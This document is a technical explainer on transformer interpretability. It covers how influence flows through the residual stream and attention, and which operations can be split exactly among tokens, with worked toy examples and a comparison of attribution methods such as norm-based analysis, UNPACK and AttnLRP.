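# How transformers pass influence from token to token, and which parts can be split exactly

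## The parts of a transformer and what it means to measure influence

A transformer is a neural network that computes a prediction from a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most large language models are *decoders*. At each position in a text, they score every token in their vocabulary as a candidate for the next token, using only the tokens up to that position. The score for "Paris" after "The capital of France is" depends on five tokens, and we can ask how much each one affected it.

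Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, have measured influence using attention weights, gradients, deletion experiments, and schemes that divide the output among the inputs. The results often conflict. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that different methods can produce substantially different explanations of the same prediction. Some of this conflict arises because the methods measure different quantities that are all called influence. The rest arises because some of the transformer's operations can be split exactly among tokens, while others have no natural split.

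### From token to logit

If each word of "The capital of France is" is one token, "France" is at position 4. The model first looks up a vector for "France", called its embedding, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. Position 4 then keeps a single vector of that length, the *residual stream*, and each block adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers.

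A layer has two blocks, attention and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and in current models a normalisation step comes before each. Normalisation gives the block a rescaled copy of the stream and leaves the stream itself alone. The common form, LayerNorm, subtracts the mean $\mu(x)$ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$:

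$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta ,$$

where $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. RMSNorm, the version in the Llama models, skips the mean and the shift and divides by the root mean square of the entries.

Attention is the only part of a transformer that combines vectors from different positions. An attention block consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors from every position's normalised stream: a query, a key and a value. To update position 5 ("is"), the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the keys at positions 1 to 5. A softmax exponentiates the five results and divides each exponential by their total, which gives positive weights that add to 1. The head then averages the five value vectors with these weights, maps the average back to the length of the residual stream, and adds it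 at position 5. If the weight on position 4 ("France") is 0.6, the head adds 0.6 times the mapped value vector of "France" to the stream at "is".

The MLP block works on one position at a time. In its plain form, it multiplies the normalised vector by a matrix that makes it much longer, passes every entry through a nonlinear activation function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return the vector to its original length. The gated form, such as SwiGLU in Llama 3, computes two long vectors, passes one through the activation function, and multiplies the two entry by entry.

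After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at position 5 once more and takes its dot product with a learned vector for each vocabulary token. These vectors make up the unembedding matrix, and each dot product is a *logit*, the raw score of one candidate token. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no absolute meaning. Researchers therefore often analyse the difference between two logits, such as the logit of "Paris" minus that of "London".

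### One layer in symbols

Let $x_i^{l}$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, as a column vector of length $d$, with $x_i^{0}$ the embedding. A tilde marks a normalised copy, so $\tilde x_i^{l}=\mathrm{Norm}(x_i^{l})$. For head $h$ of layer $l$, the attention weight with which position $i$ takes in position $j$ is

$$a_{ij}^{l,h}=\underset{j\le i}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{(W_Q^{l,h}\tilde x_i^{\,l-1})^{\top}(W_K^{l,h}\tilde x_j^{\,l-1})}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

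where $d_h$ is the length of the head's queries and keys. The layer then makes two additions:

$$u_i^{l}=x_i^{\,l-1}+\sum_h\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}^{l,h}\,W_{OV}^{l,h}\,\tilde x_j^{\,l-1},$$

$$x_i^{l}=u_i^{l}+\mathrm{MLP}^{l}(\tilde u_i^{l}).$$

The matrix $W_{OV}^{l,h}=W_O^{l,h}W_V^{l,h}$ is the head's *value-output map*: it makes the value vector and carries it back to length $d$ in one step. Real implementations keep the two factors apart, because multiplying them out would be very slow, but the result is the same. For an MLP input $z$ and activation function $\phi$, the two kinds of block are

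$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=W_{\text{out}}\,\phi(W_{\text{in}}z)\qquad\text{(plain)},$$

$$\mathrm{MLP}(z)=W_{\text{out}}\big(\phi(W_{\text{gate}}z)\odot W_{\text{up}}z\big)\qquad\text{(gated)}.$$

The logit of token $w$ at the last position $n$ is $s_w=r_w^{\top}\tilde x_n^{L}$, where $r_w$ is the unembedding vector of $w$ and $L$ is the number of layers.

These equations omit the bias vectors in the attention and MLP blocks. Many recent models don't have these biases, and in models that do, they add terms that don't come from any token. Newer variants mostly keep the same structure. In grouped-query attention, for example, several heads share their key and value matrices, which doesn't change the sums. Mixture-of-experts layers differ because a router selects a few of many MLPs at each position, so the choice of weights also depends on the input.

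Because every block adds its output to the stream, a logit can be split by component with little extra work. One head's contribution is the dot product of $r_w$ with what the head wrote at position $n$, after applying the final normalisation with its scale fixed at the value from that run. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this technique as direct logit attribution. A researcher can use it to find that, say, head 7 of layer 20 added 1.3 to the logit of "Paris", but not how much of the 1.3 came from "France" and how much from "capital", because the vectors that the head averaged already mixed information from several tokens.

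### Three quantities with one name

A *contribution* is a share of the output the model actually produced. *Sensitivity* is a derivative, the rate at which the output changes when an input moves slightly. An *intervention effect* is the change in the output when someone removes or replaces an input and runs the model again. Researchers commonly use all three to study language models. They measure sensitivity by the length of the gradient of $s_w$ with respect to a token's embedding, and often take the dot product of the gradient and the embedding ("gradient × input") to get a number that looks more like a share. To measure an intervention effect, they delete the token and record the drop in the logit or probability.

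The three measures hardly differ for a sum. If $y=a+b$, with $a=2$ and $b=3$, then $a$ contributes 2, removing it lowers $y$ by 2, and the derivative with respect to $a$, which is 1, times the value of $a$ is also 2. The measures do differ for a product, such as $y=ab$, which equals 6 with the same values.

| Quantity | for $a=2$ | for $b=3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (derivative) | 3 | 2 | 5 |
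| Gradient × input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Intervention effect (set to 0) | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Contribution (equal split) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Removing either factor reduces the product from 6 to 0, so the two separate effects add up to 12. Removing both at once also reduces it by only 6. The product is an *interaction term*, meaning it exists only when both inputs are present. The equal split in the last row does add up to 6, and integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight line from zero to the actual input, gives the same split. Splitting the product equally is still a convention, though a reasonable one, because the formula $ab$ doesn't determine each factor's share.

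The effects of removing inputs one at a time can also sum to less than the output. Let $y=\max(a,b)$ with both inputs at 2. Removing either one leaves the other at 2, so the output stays at 2 and the two effects sum to 0. Ferrando and colleagues describe similar cases of self-repair in trained transformers, in which later components compensate for a part that an experimenter has removed.

The experimenter also has to decide what removal means. Resetting $a$ to 1 instead of 0 lowers the product by 3, and resetting $b$ to 1 lowers it by 4. For a token, the options include deleting it, swapping in another word, or replacing it with a zero or average vector. Some of these give the model an input unlike anything in its training, which makes the measured drop harder to interpret.

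Real transformers contain products similar to this toy one. In the layer equations, an attention weight multiplies a vector, and both depend on the input. Normalisation multiplies the stream by one over its standard deviation, and a gated MLP multiplies two functions of the same vector.

### Completeness and exact factorisation

A set of contributions has *completeness* if they add up to the original value, together with any separate bias term. Some methods are designed to have this property, such as layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network by custom rules that keep the total constant from layer to layer. Gradient × input and removal both lack it, since for the product $ab$ their contributions don't add up to $ab$.

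Completeness is worth having but easy to get. For $y=ab$ the splits (3, 3), (6, 0) and (100, −94) are all complete. A stricter property rules out arbitrary splits. An operation *factorises exactly* over tokens when the part given to each token is a linear function of that token's own vector, and the parts sum to the output:

$$F(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\sum_{j}A_j x_j+c ,$$

with $c$ for any bias. The equation has to hold for all values of the vectors $x_j$, with the matrices $A_j$ and the bias $c$ unchanged. If it only had to hold for one input, anyone could pick matrices after the fact that made the sum come out right.

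By this standard $ab$ does not factorise, because it can't be written as a fixed multiple of $a$ plus a fixed multiple of $b$ plus a constant for all values of $a$ and $b$. If we *freeze* $b$, meaning we hold it at its original-run value of 3, the product becomes $3a$, which is linear, and the whole 6 is attributed to $a$. If we freeze $a$ instead, the product becomes $2b$, and the whole 6 is attributed to $b$. Both divisions are exact, but they contradict each other. So it is of little use to claim that some part of a transformer splits exactly without listing what was frozen.

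For attention, the usual choice is to freeze the weights $a_{ij}^{l,h}$ and the normalisation scales. Each head's output is then a sum of fixed matrices applied to token vectors. Elhage and colleagues note that in a model with only attention blocks, the logits become a linear function of the tokens if one also ignores normalisation. An MLP block has no equally natural choice, because applying its activation function to a sum does not give the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results.

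Even when a split is exact in this sense, a token's contribution can differ from the effect of an intervention such as deleting the token. Suppose a head averages two tokens with weights 0.6 and 0.4, and their transformed values are 10 and 5. The output is 8, which splits exactly into contributions of 6 and 2. If the first token is deleted, the softmax puts all its weight on the second and the output falls to 5, a drop of 3 rather than 6. If the second is deleted instead, the output rises to 10, even though that token contributed positively. The results differ because the split describes the original run, while each deletion creates a new run with different weights.

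### Why attention weights are not enough

Each head already has one attention weight per token, and the weights add to 1, but they leave out three things needed to measure influence. First, they ignore the size of the vectors they multiply. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) reports that in BERT, an early transformer that fills in masked words, the weight on the separator token and the length of its transformed vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heavy attention tended to fall on short vectors. In decoders, *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern, in which the first token often gets the largest weight in 98% of heads in LLaMA and other models, although it carries little information. A small vector is not always negligible, though, because the values at such positions act as a bias that all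 token outputs share, according to *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026). Second, attention weights leave out the residual path, by which a position keeps its own vector whatever the heads add. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) estimates how much of an attention block's output in BERT-base comes from other positions. The average was 97.1% using raw weights, but 18.8% using vector lengths with the residual path and normalisation included. BERT is not a decoder, so the exact figures may not carry over, but decoders also have the residual path. Third, a weight refers to a position, and after the first layer the vector at a position can mix information from several tokens. By layer 10 the stream at "France" may hold a good deal that came from "capital",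 and a head at "is" that puts a weight of 0.6 on that position takes in 0.6 of the mixture.

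## Residual connections and attention: the exact split within one layer

Holding the attention weights fixed is enough to divide an attention block's output exactly among the positions it reads, in a way that accounts for vector size and the residual path. This division covers one layer at a time, and tracing the shares back to single tokens is a separate step that carries them through all the layers. Heads read normalised vectors, but the formulas here leave out normalisation because it is a linear map plus a constant when its scale is fixed.

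### Splitting by component

If we substitute each layer's equation into the next, the stream at position $i$ after the last layer is

$$x_i^{L}=x_i^{0}+\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h o_i^{\,l,h}+m_i^{\,l}\Big),$$

where $o_i^{\,l,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in layer $l$ and $m_i^{\,l}$ is the output of that layer's MLP. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,057 terms in this sum at every position: 1,024 heads, 32 MLPs and the embedding.

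Most software never computes the heads' outputs separately. It stacks the heads' averaged value vectors $r^1, r^2,\dots$ into one long vector and multiplies that by a single output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting the matrix into one block of columns per head gives the same result:

$$\big[\,W_O^{1}\;\;W_O^{2}\;\cdots\big]\begin{bmatrix} r^1\\ r^2\\ \vdots\end{bmatrix}=\sum_h W_O^{h}\,r^{h}.$$

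The heads of a layer therefore work independently of one another, and the sum over heads involves no approximation.

### Splitting by source position

To split by position, we open up a single head. Its averaged value vector at position $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}W_Vx_j$. The output matrix then multiplies this average, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding:

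$$o_i=W_O\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}W_Vx_j=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j .$$

With $a_{ij}$ frozen, the term for position $j$ is a fixed matrix times $x_j$, and it contains no other position's vector. The residual path adds $x_i$ unchanged, which belongs to position $i$ itself. Putting the two together for all heads gives the stream after the attention block:

$$u_i=\sum_{j\le i}T_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad T_{ij}=\delta_{ij}I+\sum_h a_{ij}^{h}\,W_{OV}^{h},$$

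where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is the identity matrix. This is an exact factorisation in the sense defined earlier. The vector $T_{ij}x_j$ is the contribution of position $j$ to position $i$. In the first layer $x_j$ is a token's embedding, so there the contribution belongs to a single token.

We have to multiply each head's matrix by that head's attention weight before adding the heads' outputs. If two heads both put a weight of 0.5 on "France", and one head's matrix is the exact negative of the other's, their outputs from "France" cancel. Averaging the two attention weights would still give 0.5.

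### A layer with two tokens

Suppose the residual stream holds one number per position instead of a long vector. Position 1 holds 2 and position 2 holds 1. The layer has one attention head, whose value-output map multiplies by 0.4. Position 2 puts a weight of 0.75 on position 1 and 0.25 on itself. Position 1 can attend only to itself, so it puts a weight of 1 on itself.

The new value at position 2 is its old value plus what the head adds:

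$$1+0.4\,(0.75\cdot 2+0.25\cdot 1)=1+0.6+0.1=1.7 .$$

| Value at position 2 | from token 1 | from token 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual path | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention head | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| New value | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The row totals are the split by component and the column totals are the split by token. Direct logit attribution uses only the row totals.

Position 1 becomes $2+0.4\cdot 2=2.8$, all of it from token 1. We can write the whole layer as a matrix, with one row for each position that receives and one column for each position that it reads:

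$$\begin{bmatrix}1.4&0\\0.3&1.1\end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix}2\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}2.8\\1.7\end{bmatrix}.$$

The 0.3 is the attention weight 0.75 times the map 0.4. The entries 1.4 and 1.1 each include a 1 from the residual path. One entry is zero because a position in a decoder can't attend to later positions.

### Where a head reads and what it moves

The 0.75 and the 0.4 come from different parts of the head, which Elhage and colleagues analyse separately. The query-key part determines where the head attends. Before scaling and the softmax, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is $x_i^{\top}W_{QK}x_j$, where $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$. The value-output part, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head moves from a position it attends to. The attention weight depends on the vectors at both positions and, through the softmax, on those at every other position that $i$ can attend to. For a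 given weight, the vector that arrives from position $j$ depends on $x_j$ alone, so two positions that put the same weight on "France" receive exactly the same vector from it.

This separation limits what one head can do. Suppose a head attends to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". The head moves the same information from "keep" whether it attends from "in" or from "at", so it must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". Elhage and colleagues report often seeing such errors in the predictions of one-layer models.

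A head also moves only part of what it reads. In most of the models that Elhage and colleagues trained, the stream had length 768 and each of 12 heads had value vectors of length 64. The value-output map is therefore a 768 × 768 matrix of rank at most 64, and the component of $x_j$ in its null space contributes nothing through that head, however large the attention weight.

For a whole sequence, we can stack the stream into a matrix $X$ with one row per position. The attention pattern $A$ mixes the rows, and the value-output map changes each row separately. Because the two act on different sides of $X$, it makes no difference which goes first. Elhage and colleagues write this as a tensor product:

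$$h(X)=(A\otimes W_{OV})\cdot X=A\,X\,W_{OV}^{\top}.$$

An attention block with its residual path is then $\mathrm{Id}\otimes\mathrm{Id}+\sum_h A^{h}\otimes W_{OV}^{h}$. In the two-token example, $W_{OV}$ is 0.4, and adding 0.4 times the attention pattern to the identity matrix gives the layer matrix above. The residual path behaves like one more head, which reads only its own position and copies everything. Elhage and colleagues mention treating it as a head but keep it separate because, they say, it has different properties. A later article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, uses a model of an attention layer that combines the heads' patterns and can add an identity pattern to imitate the residual connection.

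The notation is most useful for a model with one attention layer and no MLP. With $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix, the map from tokens to logits is

$$\mathrm{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_h A^{h}\otimes\big(W_UW_{OV}^{h}W_E\big).$$

The first term is the direct path from the current token to the prediction. It can represent only which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". In each of the other terms, the matrix in brackets has a row and a column for every vocabulary token, and an entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head puts all its weight on another. For a source token $j$, the contribution through the heads to the logit of $w$ at the last position is

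$$\sum_h a_{nj}^{h}\;r_w^{\top}W_{OV}^{h}\,x_j^{0},$$

and the last token also receives the direct-path term $r_w^{\top}x_n^{0}$. These numbers add up to the logit.

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each head's matrix has some 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect in full. Elhage and colleagues summarised the matrices by their eigenvalues, where positive values suggest that a head raises the logits of the tokens it reads. By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were largely copying, though they warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some tokens' own logits. Their models have no MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and they consider this a major weakness of the work.

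### Measuring each share by its length

Each contribution is a single number in the toy layer, but in a real model it is a vector with hundreds or thousands of entries, so researchers need a way to compare contributions. In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues proposed using the length, or norm, of each weighted vector, $\lVert a_{ij}W_{OV}x_j\rVert$, in place of the weight $a_{ij}$. They ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages and found that, within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths of the transformed vectors $W_{OV}x_j$ was on average 22% of the mean. More common words tended to have shorter transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length. The attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency (0.06), so an analysis of the weights alone would have missed that BERT reduced the contributions of common words.

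They also tested the measure in a German-to-English translation model, where reference alignments record which source word corresponds to which translated word. The lengths recovered these alignments more accurately than the weights did. This is better evidence than a plausible-looking attention map because the reference alignments provide an independent check. However, the result concerns word alignment, which is not the same as a word's effect on the output.

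In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues added the residual path and normalisation. They compared the length of everything that arrives from other positions with the length of what a position keeps from itself. Leaving normalisation aside, this *context-mixing ratio* is

$$r_i=\frac{\big\lVert\sum_{j\ne i}T_{ij}x_j\big\rVert}{\big\lVert\sum_{j\ne i}T_{ij}x_j\big\rVert+\lVert T_{ii}x_i\rVert}.$$

At position 2 of the toy layer, the ratio is 0.6/1.7, or about 35%. The attention weight alone would give 75%, and the weighted values without the residual path would give 86%.

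In BERT-base, the average share from other positions was 85.2% when measured by vector lengths alone. Including the residual path lowered it by far the most, to 22.3%, and including normalisation lowered it further, to the 18.8% reported earlier. An earlier method, attention rollout, was based on the assumption that attention and the residual path always contribute equally, and it gave 48.6%, more than double the measured share.

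Individual positions vary widely around the average, from 1.3% to 61.3%. Across 32 models of the BERT type, the residual path generally contributed more than context, though the gap was narrower in small models: the share from context was 37% in BERT-tiny and 15% in BERT-large. Kobayashi and colleagues attribute the low shares from context to two causes. First, the value-output maps in BERT-base shrink vectors to 0.88 of their length, by a rough estimate, while those in BERT-tiny enlarge them by a factor of 1.86. Second, heavy attention tends to fall on short vectors, as described earlier.

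Accounting for the residual path also improves agreement with gradient × input, another scoring method. In *GlobEnc*, Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) combined such single-layer scores over all the layers of BERT. In a sentiment classifier, the rank correlation with gradient × input was 0.44 for vector lengths without the residual path, 0.48 with the path fixed at half, and 0.73 with its measured size. Gradient × input is only one kind of score, so the higher correlation doesn't show that the method predicts the effect of removing a token.

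These percentages may not hold for current language models, which differ from BERT in both architecture and training task. BERT normalises after adding the attention output to the stream, whereas current decoders normalise before the block. The same kind of split can still be calculated for decoders, as Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) showed for two small ones, GPT-2 and OPT, in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*. In training, BERT only has to reproduce the word already there at most positions, which favours keeping a position's own vector. In its middle and later layers, the share from context rose to between 19% and 30% at masked positions, compared with 15% to 20% overall. A decoder has to predict a new token at every position, so it may well need more from context than BERT does at an ordinary word.

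*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) reports a related measurement for a large decoder, Llama 3.1 70B. It compares the length of each block's output with the length of the stream it joins, using ten maths word problems. The ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. Some of this drop is expected, because the stream grows as blocks add to it while normalisation keeps their inputs at a similar scale. So the residual path outweighs attention in the later layers of this model too. But the measurements cover whole blocks and don't separate what a head reads at its own position from what it reads at other positions, so they aren't mixing ratios.

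Another drawback of using vector length to measure influence is that lengths don't add up. If one position contributes 3 along some direction and another contributes −2, the lengths are 3 and 2, but the sum has length 1. The dot products of the contributions with a fixed vector in that direction do add up, and here they are 3 and −2 if the vector has length 1. If the fixed vector is instead the unembedding vector of a predicted token, the dot products are also in units of that token's logit. Length doesn't require a target, so it suits a study of mixing in general. But a long contribution can have no effect on a particular prediction if it points in a direction the prediction doesn't use.

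### Additive but not linear

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as having a deeply linear structure, and other researchers have used this to justify methods that read or edit the stream in the middle layers. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, John Hewitt objects that the additive form supports much less than this. The stream is linear in the block outputs because it is their sum, each with a coefficient of 1. Hewitt points out that the activations of any network can be written as a weighted sum of layer outputs. In a network without residual connections, the current vector is the latest layer's output times 1 plus every earlier output times 0. If the form of the sum were enough to make a transformer linear, every other neural network would be linear too.

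A full transformer layer is not linear in the previous layer's vectors. Suppose someone adds a vector $v$ to the stream at layer 10. Every block after layer 10 then receives a different input and produces a different output, so the terms of the sum from layer 11 on are no longer the ones we recorded. If the later layers were linear in the right way, we could work out the change at layer 30 from $v$ and a fixed matrix. Hewitt attributes the nonlinearity mostly to the MLPs and normalisation, and also to attention. He accepts that such edits often work in practice, perhaps because residual connections make certain functions easier to learn, but he wants researchers to defend them by their results and not by the architecture.

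The objection is correct about what additivity can predict, but the two sums are not equally informative. Without residual connections, the only non-zero term is the last layer's output, so the sum attributes everything to that layer. With residual connections, the output of layer 3 is still a term in the final stream, and its dot product with an unembedding vector gives its direct share of the logit in that run. The split by source position also relies on more than additivity. The matrices $T_{ij}$ give a linear function of the previous layer's vectors, but they cover only the attention block and require freezing the attention weights and normalisation. A sum of block outputs doesn't require this freezing, but it doesn't show how each output depends on its input.

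The sum by component needs careful interpretation even as a record of one run, because later terms can cancel earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and MLP neurons remove information from the stream by writing its negative. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that most layers in the first half of the model wrote vectors pointing partly against the existing stream, while the second half mostly reinforced it. They interpreted the opposing vectors as erasing information. An early block can therefore have a large term in the sum but leave little behind in the final vector.

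Csordás and colleagues also measured how far the terms depend on one another. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and recorded the relative change in what each later layer added. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed the later additions much more than skipping one in the second half. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. They report the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so their results show how strong the dependence can get but overstate what is typical.

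The toy layer shows the same dependence inside a single attention block. If the head's score is $\ln 3$ times the product of the values at the two positions, the scores for position 2 are $2\ln 3$ and $\ln 3$, and the softmax gives the weights 0.75 and 0.25 used above. When token 1 changes from 2 to 3, the frozen matrix gives a new value of $0.3\cdot 3+1.1=2.0$ at position 2. If we run the layer again, the first score rises to $3\ln 3$, the weights become 0.9 and 0.1, and the new value is $1+0.4\,(0.9\cdot 3+0.1\cdot 1)=2.12$. Of the total increase of 0.42, 0.30 comes from the value-output part and 0.12 from the change in the attention weights.

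## What must be held fixed: attention weights, normalisation and biases

When token 1 rose from 2 to 3 in the toy layer, 0.12 of the increase at position 2 came from a change in the attention weights. That 0.12 can't be assigned to any token when the weights are frozen. Freezing the normalisation scale leaves out a similar effect. Biases are a different problem, because they are part of the sum but don't come from any token.

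### Influence through queries and keys

Suppose a head at "is" in "The capital of France is" attends noticeably only to "The" and "France". Along some direction of interest, the head's transformed value is 10 for "France" and 0 for "The". An earlier layer has copied information from "capital" into the stream at "is", which changes the query and raises the score of "France" from 0 to $\ln 9$, about 2.2, while the score of "The" stays at 0. The softmax gives "France" a weight of 0.9 and "The" a weight of 0.1, so the head outputs 9 along that direction.

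Freezing the weights attributes the whole output of 9 to "France" and none of it to "capital". But without the information from "capital", both scores would be 0, both weights would be 0.5, and the output would be 5. So "capital" raised the output by 4 without supplying any of the vectors that the head averaged.

A token can also influence the output through its own key, by drawing attention weight away from other positions, as in the earlier example of deleting a token. If an earlier layer has copied information from that token to another position, the copied information can change the key at that position too.

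Trained models use these routes. GPT-2 small usually completes "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to" with "Alice". Wang and colleagues traced the heads responsible in 2023, and *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) uses their findings as a test case. Some heads detect that the second "Bob" is a repeat. Others pass this information to the last position, where it changes the queries of later heads that copy a name into the prediction, so they attend more to "Alice". A split through values alone would show that these heads copy "Alice", but not that the second "Bob" led them to attend to it.

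### Splitting an attention score

The score itself is easier to divide than the weight. Let $c_{i,a}$ be what writer $a$ added to the stream at position $i$, where a writer is the embedding or any earlier head or MLP. With the normalisation scales frozen and absorbed into these vectors, the score is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_a\sum_b c_{i,a}^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,c_{j,b}.$$

Each term in the score comes from a pair of writers, one on the query side and one on the key side. The score is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in the query or the key when the other is fixed. It therefore splits exactly over the writers at position $j$ if we hold the query fixed, or over the writers at position $i$ if we hold the key fixed. Llama models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, but rotation is linear, so both splits still work.

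Suppose the query is a single number made of parts 2 and 1, and the key is made of parts 3 and −1. Without the constant factor, the score is $(2+1)(3-1)=3\cdot 2=6$.

| | Key part 3 | Key part −1 | Query-side share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query part 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Query part 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Key-side share | 9 | −3 | 6 |

The query-side shares and the key-side shares each add up to 6, so using both would count the score twice. The product $ab$ has the same problem.

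A share of the score is also not a share of the attention weight. As with logits, only differences between scores affect the weights, so a writer that adds 5 to the score of every position has no effect, however large its share of each score. Chen and colleagues therefore measure how strongly a writer drives a head by the standard deviation of its score contributions across positions.

### Sending credit through the softmax

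Chen and colleagues built a method called UNPACK that follows credit backward along all three routes. It needs one forward pass, from which it records the activations, and then proceeds as follows:

1. It scores each component at the last position by the dot product of its output with the target's unembedding vector, minus the average unembedding vector of the vocabulary. The final normalisation scale is frozen.
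2. It divides a head's score among the positions the head read, according to how far each weighted value points in the target direction. For components further back, it uses the direction that the component actually wrote.
3. It gives one third of the credit to each of the query, key and value branches. The query branch leads to writers at the position doing the reading, and the key and value branches lead to writers at the position being read. On the query and key branches, writers share the credit in proportion to their contributions to the attention score.
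4. It repeats the division for each writer until the credit reaches the embeddings, then adds up the credit at each token.

MLP blocks go through similar steps, with neurons in place of source positions. Proportional shares become unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If two writers contribute 5 and −4.9 to a score, their sum is 0.1, and their shares are 50 and −49 times the credit being divided. UNPACK therefore sets a minimum size for the divisor. Without this minimum, its token rankings were no better than chance in a small test, but with it, the total credit is only approximately conserved.

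Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to the attention mechanism with a different rule for the softmax. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, adopt this rule, which uses a first-order Taylor expansion: it replaces the softmax by its tangent at the scores from the actual run. If $v_j$ is the transformed value of position $j$ along the direction of interest, the head outputs $o=\sum_j a_jv_j$, and the slope with respect to a score is

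$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j}=a_j\,(v_j-o).$$

Raising a position's score therefore increases the output only if its value is above the head's current average. For "France" the slope is $0.9\,(10-9)=0.9$. Multiplying this by the score of 2.2 gives about 2.0, half of the 4 that "capital" added when we compared the head with and without it. The tangent underestimates the effect because the softmax flattens as one weight approaches 1, and the slope is 2.5 when the two weights are equal.

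The tangent also leaves a constant. The score accounts for 2.0 of the output of 9, and the remaining 7.0 is not assigned to any score. Some remainder is unavoidable, because a softmax with every score at zero still spreads its weight evenly, and the output here would be 5. Jantsch and colleagues accept the loss of completeness to keep the calculation stable. On 200 factual prompts, the constants took up about 2.3% of the credit in each layer. This adds up over many layers, and at the input the normalised gap between the contributions and the target logit was 0.73, compared with 1.01 for gradient × input.

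Because the three branches overlap, Jantsch and colleagues also need to weight them, and they give half to values and a quarter each to queries and keys. The rules give quite different answers for the head at "is". The UNPACK row uses the rule for components further back and ignores the floor.

| Rule | "France" | "The" | "capital" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
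| UNPACK, one third per branch | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Tangent, with half for values | 5.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |

Both sets of branch weights are equal splits, but they group the factors differently, and neither grouping follows from the model. Weights of one third each come from treating query, key and value as three factors of one product. Weights of one half for the value and one quarter each for the query and key come from treating the output as a product of two factors, the attention weight and the value, and then dividing the attention weight's half equally between query and key.

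Chen and colleagues found that including all three branches gave much better token rankings than following keys alone, but they kept each branch's weight at one third throughout. Jantsch and colleagues varied the weights on factual prompts. Rankings of input tokens were best with 50% to 70% of the credit on values and the corresponding path in the MLP, while rankings of heads and neurons were best with about 20%. They chose 50% as a compromise. If the best weights depend on what a researcher wants to rank, they are a tuning choice rather than a fact about how the model computed its output.

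Tokens also have influence through the query and key routes, so a method that ignores these routes will miss tokens such as "capital". But researchers can't calculate this influence from a single run the way they can calculate the value contributions. Comparing the run with a second one would directly measure the change in the attention weights, but the researcher would have to choose the second run.

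### Dividing by a frozen scale

Normalisation splits more cleanly. Suppose the stream at one position is $x=\sum_k x_k$, with one part per source token. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so subtracting the mean causes no difficulty. The standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations, and we therefore calculate it once, from the undivided vector, and divide every part by it:

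$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)=\sum_k \gamma\odot\frac{x_k-\mu(x_k)}{\sigma(x)}+\beta .$$

For RMSNorm, the split is

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\sum_k \gamma\odot\frac{x_k}{\mathrm{rms}(x)} .$$

With the scale frozen, each term is a fixed matrix times $x_k$, and the parts add up exactly. Normalising each part by its own scale would fail because it would stretch a tiny contribution to the same length as a large one. Kobayashi and colleagues used the LayerNorm split in their 2021 study of BERT, and every decomposition method in this section relies on some version of it.

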